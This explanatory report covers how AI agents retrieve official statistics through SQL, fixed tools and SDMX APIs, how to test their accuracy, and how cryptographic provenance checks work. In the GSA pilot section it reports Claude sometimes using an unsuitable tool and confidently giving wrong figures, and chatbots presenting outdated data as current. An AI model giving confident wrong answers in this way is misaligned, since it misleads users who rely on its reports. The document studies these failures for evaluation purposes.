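With the Data Commons tools, the model fills in a form that Google's developers designed. A developer can instead let the model write queries in a database language such as SQL. AgentSUMO, a traffic-simulation system, does this with an MCP server from Anthropic. The model turns a question about the simulation's results into SQL, and the server runs it (AgentSUMO, *SQLite MCP Server*).

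This design can answer the widest range of questions. For example, a single query could find every state whose unemployment rate stayed above the national rate throughout 2025, even if no developer had built a tool for that question. *Data Commons* also supports SQL through BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, where users can combine its figures with their own data.

A database will run any valid query, including one that answers a different question from the one the user asked. Suppose one state has a labour force of 1 million and an unemployment rate of 8%, and another has a labour force of 9 million and a rate of 4%. A model asked for their combined rate might query the average of the two rates, which is 6%. The true rate is 4.4%, because the second state's labour force is nine times as large. The database would return 6% without an error, and both of the rates it averaged would be correct.

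A person who knows SQL can find this mistake by reading the query, so the operator should store every query with its answer. The operator should also limit an agent that only answers questions to reading data. The server that AgentSUMO uses, for example, has one tool for reading data and another for adding, changing or deleting them.

### Giving the model fixed tools

Fixed tools limit the mistakes a model can make. The server can reject an unknown country code or a year without data before it fetches anything, and the developer can build calculations into the tools. For example, the World Bank's Data360 server has a tool whose code ranks countries on an indicator for a given year. The agent has to supply the year, so it has to consider which one to use. Another tool lists the countries in a group such as "low income", so the model doesn't have to remember them.

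An agent can make only the kinds of queries that the tools' developers expected. Google's server doesn't support events or entities that aren't places, so it can't provide a list of hurricanes or figures for individual companies. If no tool performs a calculation, the agent has to fetch the rows and do the calculation itself, and it may not receive all the rows.

A default row limit can spoil a ranking. According to *Worldbank Tools*, a World Bank tool from Harvard's Zitnik Lab returns 1,000 rows by default, with one row for each country and year. A request for 200 countries over six years needs 1,200 rows, so 200 rows would be missing. The tool returns a notice that the table was cut short, but an agent that overlooks it would rank an incomplete list.

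Long responses can also fill the model's context. Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, found that a few very large records could do this, so it now limits each response by length rather than by number of records. It also advises developers to let agents query data as well as retrieve it. For statistics, a tool that returns the top five states is less likely to fill the context than one that returns every monthly value for all 50.

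### Translating the question into an official API call

In the IMF's StatGPT, the model only writes queries to official agencies' APIs. This task is narrower than writing free-form SQL, but the queries can reach more datasets than a set of purpose-built tools can. The main differences from a Data Commons tool call are that any agency following the SDMX standard accepts queries of the same basic form, and that the figure comes from the agency's own database rather than an aggregator's copy.

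An SDMX query consists of a dataset's identifier and a key. The key has one position for each dimension of the dataset, such as country, indicator and frequency, and the dataset's structure fixes the order of the positions. A request for annual US debt might have the key USA.DEBT.A, where DEBT is an invented code. Teal Insights' software, which builds such keys for IMF data, treats an omitted dimension as a wildcard. If an unemployment query omits sex, the API may return three rows, for men, women and both together. A program that takes the first row could present the men's rate as the national rate.

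The model has to find the right codes. A prototype in *From Natural Language to Structured Solr Queries using LLMs* (2024) gave the model a list of the fields and values it could use. The model turned a question about emissions into codes for Australia, total man-made emissions, sulphur oxides and 2013, and the search led to a dataset on air pollutants. But the search text was about sulphur dioxide, which is only one of the sulphur oxides, so the model's code was valid but slightly broader than the search text.

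### Does StatGPT return the right figure "every time"?

In its summary of *StatGPT*, the IMF claims that StatGPT retrieves the exact published figure "every time". The claim is reasonable for the last step, because once a query identifies a single series, place and date, the API returns what the agency has stored, and the same query gives the same result until the agency revises the figure. This improves on asking a chatbot directly. *StatGPT* reports that ChatGPT gave correct growth rates only 34% of the time when IMF staff repeated a request within one conversation.

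The claim doesn't cover the previous step, in which the model chooses the data series. A wrong choice there can cause a large error, as an example from the IMF's *Why the Official Statistics Community Needs StatGPT* (2025) illustrates. A chatbot gave a debt figure of 117.1. The IMF's published figures were 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, which subtracts the government's financial assets. If StatGPT chose net debt for a user who meant gross debt, it would return an exact published figure that was 25.7 points too low, compared with 6.2 points for the chatbot's figure.

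StatGPT's mistake would still be easier to find than the chatbot's if StatGPT's answer named the series. A reader who saw "net debt" could notice the mix-up, whereas the chatbot's 117.1 matched neither published figure.

Many ordinary questions fit more than one data series. IMF slides on *StatGPT* from November 2024 show 15 places a user could look for indicators of US growth and inflation, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics to commercial data vendors. Connecting an agent only to official agencies removes some of these sources, but the agent still has to choose between official measures of inflation, such as the consumer price index and the price index for personal consumption.

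One remedy is to ask the user. In an example from the *GTDC Portal Guide*, a user requests Japan's government debt for 2023. The assistant offers a choice between government debt in the IMF's World Economic Outlook and portfolio investment in government debt securities from balance-of-payments data. It recommends the World Economic Outlook for a general overview. (GTDC may stand for Global Trusted Data Commons, in which case the guide is an early sign of how people would query it.)

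The user in the example picks the balance-of-payments data. Those figures cover cross-border investment, so they don't show how much the Japanese government owes in total. The assistant would be right to return them, since the user asked for them, but someone who didn't know the difference would get the wrong number. Asking the user to choose works best when each option comes with a sentence on what it measures.

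StatGPT's range also depends on which agencies offer suitable APIs. The evaluation of version 2.0 used eight public datasets and involved more than 100 people from statistical organisations, according to BigDATAwire's *EPAM Unveils StatGPT 2.0 Platform with IMF, Enhancing Global Data Accessibility*. Eight datasets are too few to generalise to official statistics as a whole.

For questions that users ask often, an operator can choose the data series in advance instead of leaving the choice to the model. For example, a statistician decides once that "unemployment rate" for US states means a particular seasonally adjusted series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and a program inserts that series' code whenever the question comes up. For other questions, the agent can show the user the series it has chosen and ask for confirmation before fetching the value.

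## Testing whether the agent retrieves the right figure

An operator can measure how often an agent picks the right series, place and date by asking it questions with known answers. The GSA and the IMF have published tests of this kind. Newer models have surpassed the ones tested, but the results still show where retrieval fails and how a test score can mislead.

### The GSA pilot

Mendoza and colleagues ran their pilot in July and August 2025 on two datasets. The CDC's PLACES is a simple table. USAspending draws on more than 400 government sources, and its API has over a hundred endpoints (addresses that each return one kind of data). The team wrote 40 questions in three categories:

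- 12 retrieval questions, such as the percentage of adults in Miami-Dade County who had asthma in 2022
- 13 methodology questions, such as how PLACES produces its estimates
- 15 interpretation questions, such as whether the Indian Health Service or the Bureau of Indian Affairs awarded more money to tribal governments in 2021.

For the baseline, the team put each question ten times to the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and Gemini (2.5 Flash), in a new chat each time. Both did well on methodology questions, probably because public web pages explain the methods in ordinary text. ChatGPT was correct in 93% of trials for PLACES and Gemini in 88%, and both scored 100% for USAspending. Both did badly at retrieving figures. On PLACES, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer in 73% of trials, and Gemini gave no answer in 63%. The team suspects that the models' web tools couldn't read either site properly,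 because both sites load their figures with JavaScript. A user who gets a good explanation of the PLACES method has little reason to doubt the number that comes with it.

Most of the wrong PLACES answers came from the two-year lag between the CDC's health survey and the release based on it. The lag exists because PLACES also needs Census Bureau data that arrive about a year after the survey, and the CDC must then model the local estimates. When the team asked for a 2022 figure, the models typically used the 2022 release, which mostly describes 2020, instead of the 2024 release.

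The team then tried to find out whether better prompts would help. It gave GPT-4.1 six retrieval questions per dataset in seven forms:

1. the question alone
2. the question with a request to cite sources
3. the question with a request to cite sources and justify the choice
4. the question with the dataset's name
5. a request to write the API query that would answer it
6. the same request with a link to the API's documentation
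7. the question with the API's response pasted in.

Rewording the question barely helped, as only 4.2% of the answers were correct. The model wrote a valid API query 17% of the time, but when given the API's response, it almost always found the right value. The team concluded that models can read statistical data but can't find them. That conclusion is fair for these questions, but the team had already selected the right response, so the model could not choose the wrong county or year.

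For the last round, the team built an MCP server for each dataset and switched to Claude Sonnet 4, which it describes as the only model that supported MCP at the time. With the servers, Claude correctly answered all ten PLACES questions and 17 of the 19 USAspending questions that the server could handle (89.5%). Of the two failures, one was only partly wrong and the other was caused by a USAspending endpoint being down. With the server, one USAspending question took about a minute to answer correctly, while an agent that operated the USAspending website through a browser spent more than 16 minutes on the same question and got it wrong.

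### What the rise from 18% to 95% compares

The pilot's report quotes several baselines, which come from different models and questions:

| Result | Model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 0% | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct answers to retrieval questions at baseline |
| 4.2% | GPT-4.1 | Correct answers with reworded prompts |
| 17% | GPT-4.1 | Valid API queries |
| 18% | Claude Sonnet 4 | Correct answers without the servers |
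| 95% | Claude Sonnet 4 | Correct answers with the servers |

The report's summary also gives the baseline by dataset: 2.1% for PLACES and 0% for USAspending. These figures don't quite agree with the baselines by model, which are 5% and 0%.

The rise from 18% to 95% compares Claude Sonnet 4 with and without the servers, so a change of model can't explain it. Mendoza and colleagues don't show the calculation, but both numbers match a simple average of the scores on the two datasets. Without a server, Claude answered none of the PLACES questions and got seven of the 19 USAspending questions right (37%). Averaging 0% and 37% gives 18%, and averaging the scores with the servers, 100% and 89.5%, gives 95%. If all 29 questions counted equally, the rise would be from 24% to 93%.

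The servers seem to explain the gain on these questions, but the questions favored them. The team wrote a new set for PLACES, partly to exercise the tools it had just built. It scored three USAspending questions separately because they needed endpoints it had not included, and the servers did not improve accuracy on those. Every question named its dataset, so Claude never had to work out which one to search. An operator is likely to see a lower score if its users ask questions that don't name a dataset, such as "How common is asthma in Miami?"

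The servers also gave Claude both access to the data and descriptions of when and how to use each tool. The pilot can't show how much each contributed to the gain. An operator who connects an agent to an API without those descriptions may see a much smaller gain.

### The loss of refusals

Claude refused in 3.4% of trials with the servers, whereas without them ChatGPT gave no answer to 22% of retrieval questions and Gemini gave none to 80%.

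This comparison mixes models and questions, and the 3.4% probably covers only questions that the servers could answer, because it equals one in 29. A low refusal rate is desirable for such questions. The worrying results are for the three USAspending questions outside the server's range, such as how much the Education Department committed in direct payments to individuals in 2020. Claude sometimes gave no answer to these questions without the server, but with it sometimes used an unsuitable tool and reported a wrong figure. Three questions are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a confident wrong answer is more likely to mislead users than a refusal.

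Mendoza and colleagues suggest instructing the model to decline questions that its tools can't answer, or adding a program that reports the limits of the data. They present these as ideas for research and did not test them.

### The IMF's growth-rate test

The IMF tested ChatGPT without a special data tool. The blog Conversable Economist reproduces the prompt, which asked for a table of economic growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest *World Economic Outlook*. The IMF staff entered it 25 times:

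| Set-up | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| A new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| One conversation with the *World Economic Outlook* loaded | 5 | 14% |

These percentages are probably shares of individual figures that were correct. They can't be shares of entirely correct tables, because ten tables could only produce multiples of 10%, and five tables only multiples of 20%. Each table had 56 figures (seven countries times eight years), so 34% would be about 190 correct figures out of 560. The chance of getting a whole table without errors would then have been much lower.

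The test doesn't show that staying in one conversation improves accuracy, because the model can see its earlier answers and copy them. The ten tables are therefore closer to one long trial than to ten separate ones, and the same is true of the five tables with the document loaded. The 14% score is still a warning that supplying the right document doesn't guarantee the right figures. GPT-4.1 did far better in the GSA pilot, where it received a short API response that contained little except the answer.

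### What newer models have changed

Nobody appears to have repeated either test with the models of late 2026. The US Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation are developing an open-source tool to measure how accurately language models use federal data. *Empowering Generative AI with Trusted Federal Data* (2026), a webinar summary from the National Institute of Statistical Sciences, described the tool in January as a planned shared service for agencies.

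The closest thing to a follow-up is *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to query Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The 30 tasks included finding the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. Sonnet 5 attempted each task three times in each of four set-ups. An answer counted as correct only if the program ran and the dataset, filters, values, unit and form of the result were all right.

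| What the model received | Attempts allowed | Programs that ran | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the dataset's name | 1 | 78.9% | 27.8% |
| The same, plus a description of the dataset's codes and units | 1 | 76.7% | 51.1% |
| The same description, plus error messages after a failure | 3 | 100% | 76.7% |
| The same description, without error messages | 3 | 96.7% | 76.7% |

The description of codes and units made the largest difference to the programs' queries. Without it, 39 of 90 answers used the wrong filters, such as the wrong age group, compared with four when it was included. Extra attempts also helped, but adding error messages to them made no measurable difference, since fetching data for the wrong population doesn't trigger an error.

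Newer models seem much better at writing queries that run. In 2025, GPT-4.1 wrote a valid API query 17% of the time, whereas almost 80% of Sonnet 5's programs ran even without a list of codes. The datasets and scoring differ, so this is only a rough comparison. Choosing the right data is still a problem. In Necula's two best set-ups, more than a fifth of the programs that ran returned a wrong result without raising an error. Some of these results had the wrong form, but others had the wrong unit or value.

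Scores were lower in *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026), where models had to find the right table as well as write the query. No model got more than 16% of answers fully correct. One difficulty was that regional statistics often have a separate table for each year, because municipal boundaries change. The tables' descriptions can be almost identical apart from the year.

Neither study shows the limit of what current models can do. Sonnet 5 was not Anthropic's strongest model, and Necula switched off its extended reasoning. A stronger model might correct many of these mistakes itself, but it can't infer a fact like the PLACES lag if neither its training data nor the server contains it. Operators still need to supply such facts and test whether the agent uses them.

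General chatbots have improved too. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several of them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many questions reliably, but that some presented outdated information as current or changed their answers from one day to the next.

### Choosing questions and checking the answer key

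A test should start with questions that users have asked, in their own words, because developers tend to write questions that fit their tools. An operator can take users' questions from the agent's logs or, before launch, from a statistical office's help desk. Mendoza and colleagues consulted USAspending staff about frequent questions and common misunderstandings.

Some questions should have no answer in the data. These can include:

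- a question about a year or place that the dataset doesn't cover
- a question that needs a tool the server lacks
- a question that is too vague to identify one series
- a comparison that the data are too uncertain to settle.

In a good example of an uncertain comparison, the GSA pilot asked whether Brooks County or Cameron County had more diabetes. According to the answer key, the confidence intervals (the ranges of plausible values) were too wide to tell. A later question asked whether physical or mental distress was more common in one ZIP code. The key accepted "physical distress" because its rate was 12.2%, against 12.0% for mental distress, but that difference may be due to chance.

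Each unanswerable question should have an answerable counterpart, or an agent could score well by refusing everything. Current models can pass this kind of test. In *OGD4All* (2026), a system for exploring public geographic data, GPT-4.1 rejected unanswerable questions almost perfectly when asked to decide which datasets were relevant. The same model gave many wrong answers about PLACES, so how a system frames the task matters a great deal.

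Wrong answers and refusals need separate scores. Suppose one agent gets 90 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, while another gets 85 right and declines 15. The first has higher accuracy, but a newspaper or a ministry might well prefer the second, which gave no wrong answers.

Someone who knows the data should check the answer key, because an error in it penalises correct agents. The GSA team asked which Florida county had the most adults with depression. Its key lists Bradford County, with 5,110, or Putnam County, with 14,934, after age adjustment. Neither can be right, because the same key lists 193,043 adults with asthma in Miami-Dade, at a rate of 9%, which implies more than two million adults there. Even a depression rate of 1% would give Miami-Dade over 21,000. The key seems to list the counties with the highest rates instead of the highest numbers. This question was in the baseline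 round, so it doesn't affect the 95%.

### Scoring each step

*MCP-AgentBench* (2025), a general test of agents that use MCP servers, scores only the final answer, on the sensible grounds that an agent may correct its own mistakes and that several valid routes can lead to the same result. For statistics, though, an agent can also reach the right answer without retrieving the data. In the GSA pilot, when Claude had no server, it correctly described how federal spending on different types of award had changed over a decade by relying on other sources, including think tanks. The same approach would probably have failed for a question about last month's spending.

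An operator who scores each step can see what to repair. Take the question about asthma among adults in Miami-Dade County in 2022, for which the correct figure is 9.0%, or 9.1% after adjustment for age:

| Step | What to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | The agent called the PLACES tool | It answered from memory |
| Parameters | It requested asthma, Miami-Dade County and data for 2022 | It requested the 2022 release, which describes 2020 |
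| Value | It took the right number from the response | It took the row for another county |
| Interpretation | It described the number correctly | It wrote "9.0% of residents", although the figure covers only adults |

Parameter errors usually call for better tool descriptions, while interpretation errors may call for a different model or a check on the answer. The operator should accept any suitable tool or source. Mendoza and colleagues gave Claude credit for reaching the correct answer with a tool they hadn't expected, but they note that other teams may want stricter rules.

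Separate scores can reveal differences that a single score would hide. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, the best model on this measure retrieved all the correct observations for 70% of questions, far above the share of answers that were right in every respect. *CIVI* (2026), which tests how AI systems answer questions about public services, examines tool choice by recording how often a model searches at all. It also compares the model's accuracy on the questions where it skipped the search with its accuracy on the whole test when search is off. If the two are about equal, the model is no better than chance at picking the questions it can answer without searching.

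### Keeping the data and the scoring rules fixed

An agent can fail a test because a statistical office has revised a figure since the operator wrote the answer key. Necula saved copies of the Eurostat data, calculated the correct answers from them and confirmed that the live data still matched during the test. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) replays recorded server responses during scoring, so that a rerun gives the same verdict.

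Recorded responses make it easier to compare two models, because both face the same data. But they don't show when a server has changed or gone offline, like the USAspending endpoint that kept Claude from answering a question correctly. An operator therefore needs both a fixed test for comparing versions of the agent and a smaller live test that runs regularly.

The scoring program can also mark correct answers as wrong. In Necula's original run, the instructions didn't specify how to label entries in a ranking or how to write units. The model labelled countries "geo", as Eurostat does, but the scoring program accepted only "code", so correct rankings counted as wrong. When the instructions stated the format, the score for the set-up with error messages rose from 53.3% to 76.7% with the same model and tasks. An operator should read a sample of the failed answers before blaming the model.

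### How many questions are enough

Suppose an operator wants to be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The operator needs enough trials to make that chance 5% or less:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

To claim with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below 1%, the operator needs it to answer 299 questions without an error. When there are no errors, dividing three by the number of questions approximates the upper limit on the error rate, so 300 questions give 3/300, or 1%. If the agent makes one error, the operator needs 473 questions in total to support the same claim, and two errors raise the number to 628.

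Small tests support much weaker claims. Claude answered ten out of ten PLACES questions correctly, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. This limit assumes that the questions were a random sample of what users ask, which they were not.

Ten repeats of one question aren't ten independent trials, because they share whatever makes that question easy or hard. An agent that confuses the PLACES release year with the data year will get the Miami-Dade question wrong nearly every time. If the test leaves that question out, repeating the others won't reveal the problem.

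Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information:

effective sample size = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of repeats per question, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between repeats, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always give the same result. For 30 questions with ten repeats each and no errors, the difference is large:

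| Correlation between repeats | Effective sample size | Highest error rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

A test without any errors gives no evidence about the correlation, so the cautious choice is to count only the 30 questions. Necula also treated the three attempts at each task as one group when estimating uncertainty. The description of codes and units raised accuracy by 23.3 percentage points, but with only 30 tasks the plausible range was 8.9 to 37.8 points.

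Even 300 different questions can be too similar. If they all concern PLACES, one misunderstanding about dates could affect most of the answers, and good results would be little evidence of how well the agent retrieves trade or unemployment data. The operator should draw questions from every dataset and type of request that the agent will handle, roughly in proportion to their use. Rare requests with serious consequences need a larger share than their use would give them, and a separate score.

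Repeats are still useful for measuring consistency. In the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), Microsoft Copilot got four British GDP growth figures wrong, then got all four right with the same prompt. Perplexity gave different figures on every run. One of the testers, Jaan Nellis, attributed most errors to searches that led to old web pages, according to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*. An operator who can collect 400 answers could ask 300 questions once and repeat 20 of them five more times.

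A score applies only to the versions of the model, server and instructions that the operator tested, so the agent has to be tested again if any of them changes. Computing costs are low; Necula's 360 runs cost about $6.48. The main expense is the answer key, because someone who knows the data has to check every answer and update the live test when the figures change.

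## Checking where data came from and whether it was altered

A test with known answers can show that an agent finds the right figure, but not that a figure it fetches later came from the office named as its source or arrived unaltered. Data networks usually describe where their data came from, but users often can't check the description. Cryptographic proofs would let a program check it. Several statistical bodies have tried such proofs on files, but no data commons appears to attach them to the figures it sends to agents.

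### Source links and provenance records

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to them since. Its simplest form is a link. Data Commons gives each source a dataset name and a web address, but the addresses in its documentation vary in usefulness. One for Canada's population leads to Statistics Canada's general list of data, where a user would still have to find the right table. The address for a dataset named MexicoCensus_AA2 leads to the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a UN-run site that redistributes data from many organisations, rather than to Mexico's statistical institute.

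A fuller record lists the steps in between. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a model for this called PROV. It consists of entities (things such as files or figures), activities (processes that use or produce entities) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). For an unemployment rate that reached the user through an aggregator, a PROV record might contain:

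- an entity, the statistical office's file for March
- an agent, the office, which is responsible for the file
- an activity, the import that used the file on 12 April
- an agent, the aggregator, which is responsible for the import
- an entity, the converted table that the import produced.

If the rate turns out to be wrong, an auditor can compare the file with the table and see whether the import caused the error.

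In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar model to an AI agent's steps, such as its tool calls and their results. They distinguish between recording these steps and protecting the record against later changes. They found little reporting of such protection in the 71 works they reviewed.

### What metadata formats record

Many open data portals describe their datasets in DCAT, a W3C vocabulary for catalogues. According to W3C's *Data Catalog Vocabulary (DCAT)*, version 3 adds a checksum for each downloadable form of a dataset, along with properties for tracking versions. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, so it changes if the file changes.

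Croissant, a format for machine-learning datasets, also has a field for each file's checksum (MLCommons, *Croissant*). Version 1.1, dated 29 January 2026, is meant for agents as well as people (MLCommons, *Croissant Format Specification*, 2026). MLCommons (2026) highlights that it adds usage policies that programs can enforce and a full, machine-readable history of the data. The Open Data Institute (ODI) has worked to build Croissant into CKAN, the software behind many open data portals, so that a portal can publish a dataset's history in PROV's terms.

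Google's Open Knowledge Format (OKF) covers the material that agents read before they query anything, such as table descriptions and definitions of measures. Agents increasingly write this material too. As McVeety and Hormati (2026), in *Open Knowledge format v0.2 tackles agentic trust*, point out, an agent can produce ten thousand entries overnight with no person accountable for any of them. Version 0.2, from July 2026, therefore adds optional fields that a program can check before it reads an entry. The values below come from a sample record about company revenue that Search Engine Journal reproduced, except for the last row:

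| Concern | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | sources | A revenue policy, with its author and the date of its last change |
| Trust | generated, verified | Confirmed by human:jsmith@acme on 1 July 2026 |
| Freshness | stale_after | 31 December 2026 |
| Lifecycle | status | Stable (the other values are draft and deprecated) |
| Attestation | Attested Computation, a separate type of entry | An approved calculation and a way to check that it ran |

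OKF has no overall trust score, because a score is subjective and soon out of date. A program can instead sort entries into unverified, machine-confirmed and human-reviewed, and an operator could tell an agent to use only the human-reviewed entries.

All these records help honest people find mistakes, but they don't prevent deliberate falsification. Unless users can check a record, they have to trust whoever last edited it. For example, anyone who can edit an OKF file can type "human:jsmith@acme" into it. McVeety and Hormati call the trust levels advisory and describe no signature that would tie the entry to that person. Checksums have the same weakness, because someone who replaces a file on a portal can usually replace the checksum beside it so that the two match.

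### Hashes and signatures

Cryptographic checks start with a hash, a fixed-length code that a public formula calculates from any data. SHA-256, a common formula, produces a 32-byte code. Changing one character of the data produces a very different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 code.

In August 2025 the US Department of Commerce calculated the SHA-256 hash of a PDF with its estimate of second-quarter economic growth, 3.3% at an annual rate. It posted the hash on nine public blockchains, shared databases in which nobody can quietly change an old entry. Anyone who has the PDF can calculate its hash and compare it with the posted one. The check covers only the file, so it could not have revealed an error in the department's own announcement, which described the 3.3% as growth "in July 2025" when it was the rate for April to June.

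A dataset's hash depends on how a program writes the data. Data Commons lists the 2020 population of Alameda County, California, as 1682353 from the census and as 1682353.0 from Wikidata, and these equal numbers have different hashes. A publisher therefore has to define a canonical form, one exact way of writing each dataset, before hashing it.

A digital signature ties the hash to a publisher:

1. The publisher puts the data in canonical form and calculates the hash.
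2. It combines the hash with its private key to produce a signature.
3. It publishes the data, the signature and the matching public key.
4. The recipient calculates the hash again and uses the public key to check the signature.

*Trust and Reliability for Public Sector Data* (2013) explains that any change to the data after signing invalidates the signature. The recipient must also know that the public key belongs to the publisher, which is the same problem as confirming who runs a server.

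HTTPS, the encrypted connection that most web services use, already gives an agent some of this protection by confirming the host's domain and preventing changes in transit. But it can't show whether the data was altered before it reached the host, and once the agent has saved the response, nobody else can verify where it came from.

A bare signature also doesn't show what the publisher was vouching for. A W3C Verifiable Credential does, because it is a signed statement in a standard form. A statistical office could use one to state that the file with a certain hash is its labour force release for March and that it published the file on 10 April.

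### Proving one record out of a million

To check a signature on a whole file, an agent needs the whole file, even if the user asked for one number. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. Suppose a publisher has 1,048,576 observations, which is 2 multiplied by itself 20 times. It builds the tree as follows:

1. It hashes each observation together with its variable, place, date and unit. Without these labels, a server could present a genuine 6.2 as the rate for another country.
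2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288.
3. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. That takes 20 rounds in total.
4. It signs the root.

To prove that one observation belongs to the set, a server sends it with 20 other hashes, one for each round. Each is the partner that the running result was paired with at that level. The agent's software then works its way up:

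```
h0  = H(0, record)
h1  = H(1, h0, partner 1)
h2  = H(1, h1, partner 2)
...
h20 = H(1, h19, partner 20)

Accept the record only if h20 equals the signed root.
```

H is the hash function. The 0 marks a record and the 1 marks a pair of hashes, so that an attacker can't pass off a pair of hashes as a record. The server also has to indicate whether each partner hash goes on the left or the right.

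The proof consists of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in all. Sending the hashes of all the observations instead would take about 33.6 million bytes. Doubling the number of observations adds only one hash to the proof.

Now suppose the server changes the observation from 6.2 to 5.2 and sends the same 20 hashes. The altered record gives a different h0, which changes every later hash up to h20, so h20 no longer equals the root. To get back to the signed root, the server would have to find new partner hashes, which would require breaking SHA-256.

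### A prototype for SDMX data

Rusev, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable official statistics*, built a prototype that applies these methods to SDMX files. They point out that SDMX has no built-in cryptographic way to verify where data came from or detect unauthorised changes. Four of the five researchers work at the Bank for International Settlements, one of SDMX's sponsors.

The worked example is a file of banking statistics with one series for each of three countries. The software puts each series in canonical form, hashes it and combines the hashes into a Merkle root. It posts the root on the XRP Ledger, a public blockchain. It writes the hashes, a reference to the ledger entry and a signed credential into the file's header, so the proof is sent with the data. The recipient's software recalculates the root from the data, compares it with the one on the ledger and checks the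 credential.

Publication typically took 3 to 5 seconds and verification 1 to 2 seconds on a test network with artificial data. The ledger fee would be a small fraction of a cent, and one payment can cover thousands of datasets, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Staff would still have to guard the keys and handle corrections.

A user who has the file and does one ledger lookup can learn which ledger address published the data. Rusev and colleagues write that the user can learn who published it, but an impostor could open an address, register a key for it and produce a file that passes every check. The user therefore has to get the publisher's real address from a reliable source, such as the publisher's website or the SDMX metadata service that the paper suggests.

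A conventional signature is enough if a user only wants to know whether a known office issued a file. In the paper's own comparison, checking one takes milliseconds and the cost per dataset is practically zero. The blockchain adds a public record of when each version appeared, which the office can't rewrite. This record matters most when users worry about the office itself or about pressure on it.

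The prototype hashes whole series, so an agent that needs one quarter must fetch every quarter in that series to check it. The method can be extended to single observations, but this requires more hashes. An agent's operator should run the check in ordinary code on its own machine, because an agent that uses the host's validation service still has to trust the host.

### Missing records

A valid inclusion proof shows that a record is in the signed set, but not that the server sent every record the agent asked for. If an agent requests unemployment rates for all 50 US states to find the state with the highest rate, a server can leave that state out and send the other 49 genuine records with valid proofs, and the agent would then name the wrong state.

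A program can count the results to check that all 50 states are present, but the agent doesn't know how many results to expect from a query such as "all counties with a rate above 10%". A range proof can show that none are missing if the publisher sorted the records before building the tree. For example, if the counties are sorted by unemployment rate from lowest to highest and 85 have rates above 10%, the server sends those 85 and the county just below them, at 9.9%. The left and right directions in each proof show the record's position in the tree, so the agent's software can confirm that the 86 records are next to each other and that the last one is the end of the list. If the server had removed a county, there would be a gap in the positions.

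Because the records are adjacent, they can share one proof. In a tree with 20 levels, the proof needs at most 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes.

Each tree has only one order, so a tree sorted by rate can't support a range proof for all counties from A to C in alphabetical order. The publisher would need a second tree for that. The publisher must also sign the number of records. Rusev and colleagues build this number into the root, partly because their software fills incomplete trees by repeating the last record. Without the number, a set of three records would have the same root as a set with those three records and a repeat of the last. A range proof can't show that the publisher left a county out of the tree.

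### Old versions and different versions for different users

The Commerce Department's hash will always match its August PDF, but the growth figure in that PDF was out of date within a month. On 25 September 2025, the department's Bureau of Economic Analysis revised second-quarter GDP growth to 3.8% (*Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)*, 2025). A server that still sends the August file, through neglect or on purpose, passes the hash check.

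A timestamp proves that the file existed in August, but not that nothing newer exists, so the agent also needs a recent statement from the publisher about which version is current. The publisher could sign such a statement every day, and the agent could reject any that was more than a day old. Rusev and colleagues suggest a public status page where software can look up whether a later release has replaced a dataset. An old file remains cryptographically valid in their system, so an agent that skips the lookup will accept it.

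Checking a release calendar takes less work. In its August release, BEA (2025) announced that the next estimate would appear at 8:30 a.m. on 25 September. An operator could set that time as the data's expiry date, much like OKF's stale_after field, and have the agent look for a new release afterwards. This doesn't catch unscheduled corrections.

A host can also show different versions to different users. It might send the 3.3% file to one bank and the 3.8% file to another. Both files would pass, and neither bank could detect the difference alone. If someone dishonest holds the publisher's key, the two files could even be conflicting versions of the same release.

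The remedy is a public log that lets the publisher add entries but not remove them. Web browsers rely on one such system, Certificate Transparency, to expose fraudulent website certificates. If every signed root has to appear in the log, anyone who checks it can see a second root for the same release. The log can't prevent the publisher from signing two roots, so someone has to monitor it, and agents have to reject data whose root isn't in it.

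Eurostat is testing such a record on the European Blockchain Services Infrastructure (EBSI). Each entry holds a proof of the dataset along with its issuer, time and version, while the data stay on Eurostat's site, according to EBSI's *Official statistics that remain verifiable after download*. A journalist who received a file from a colleague could check which official version it matches, if any.

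### Stolen keys and false data

A thief with the publisher's private key can sign anything, and the forgeries pass every check until the publisher revokes the key. Publishers can reduce the risk by keeping keys in special hardware and requiring several people to approve each signature. A public log of signatures limits the damage because it shows which ones were made before the theft and are still reliable. Without a log, the thief could backdate a forgery, and users might have to distrust everything the key ever signed.

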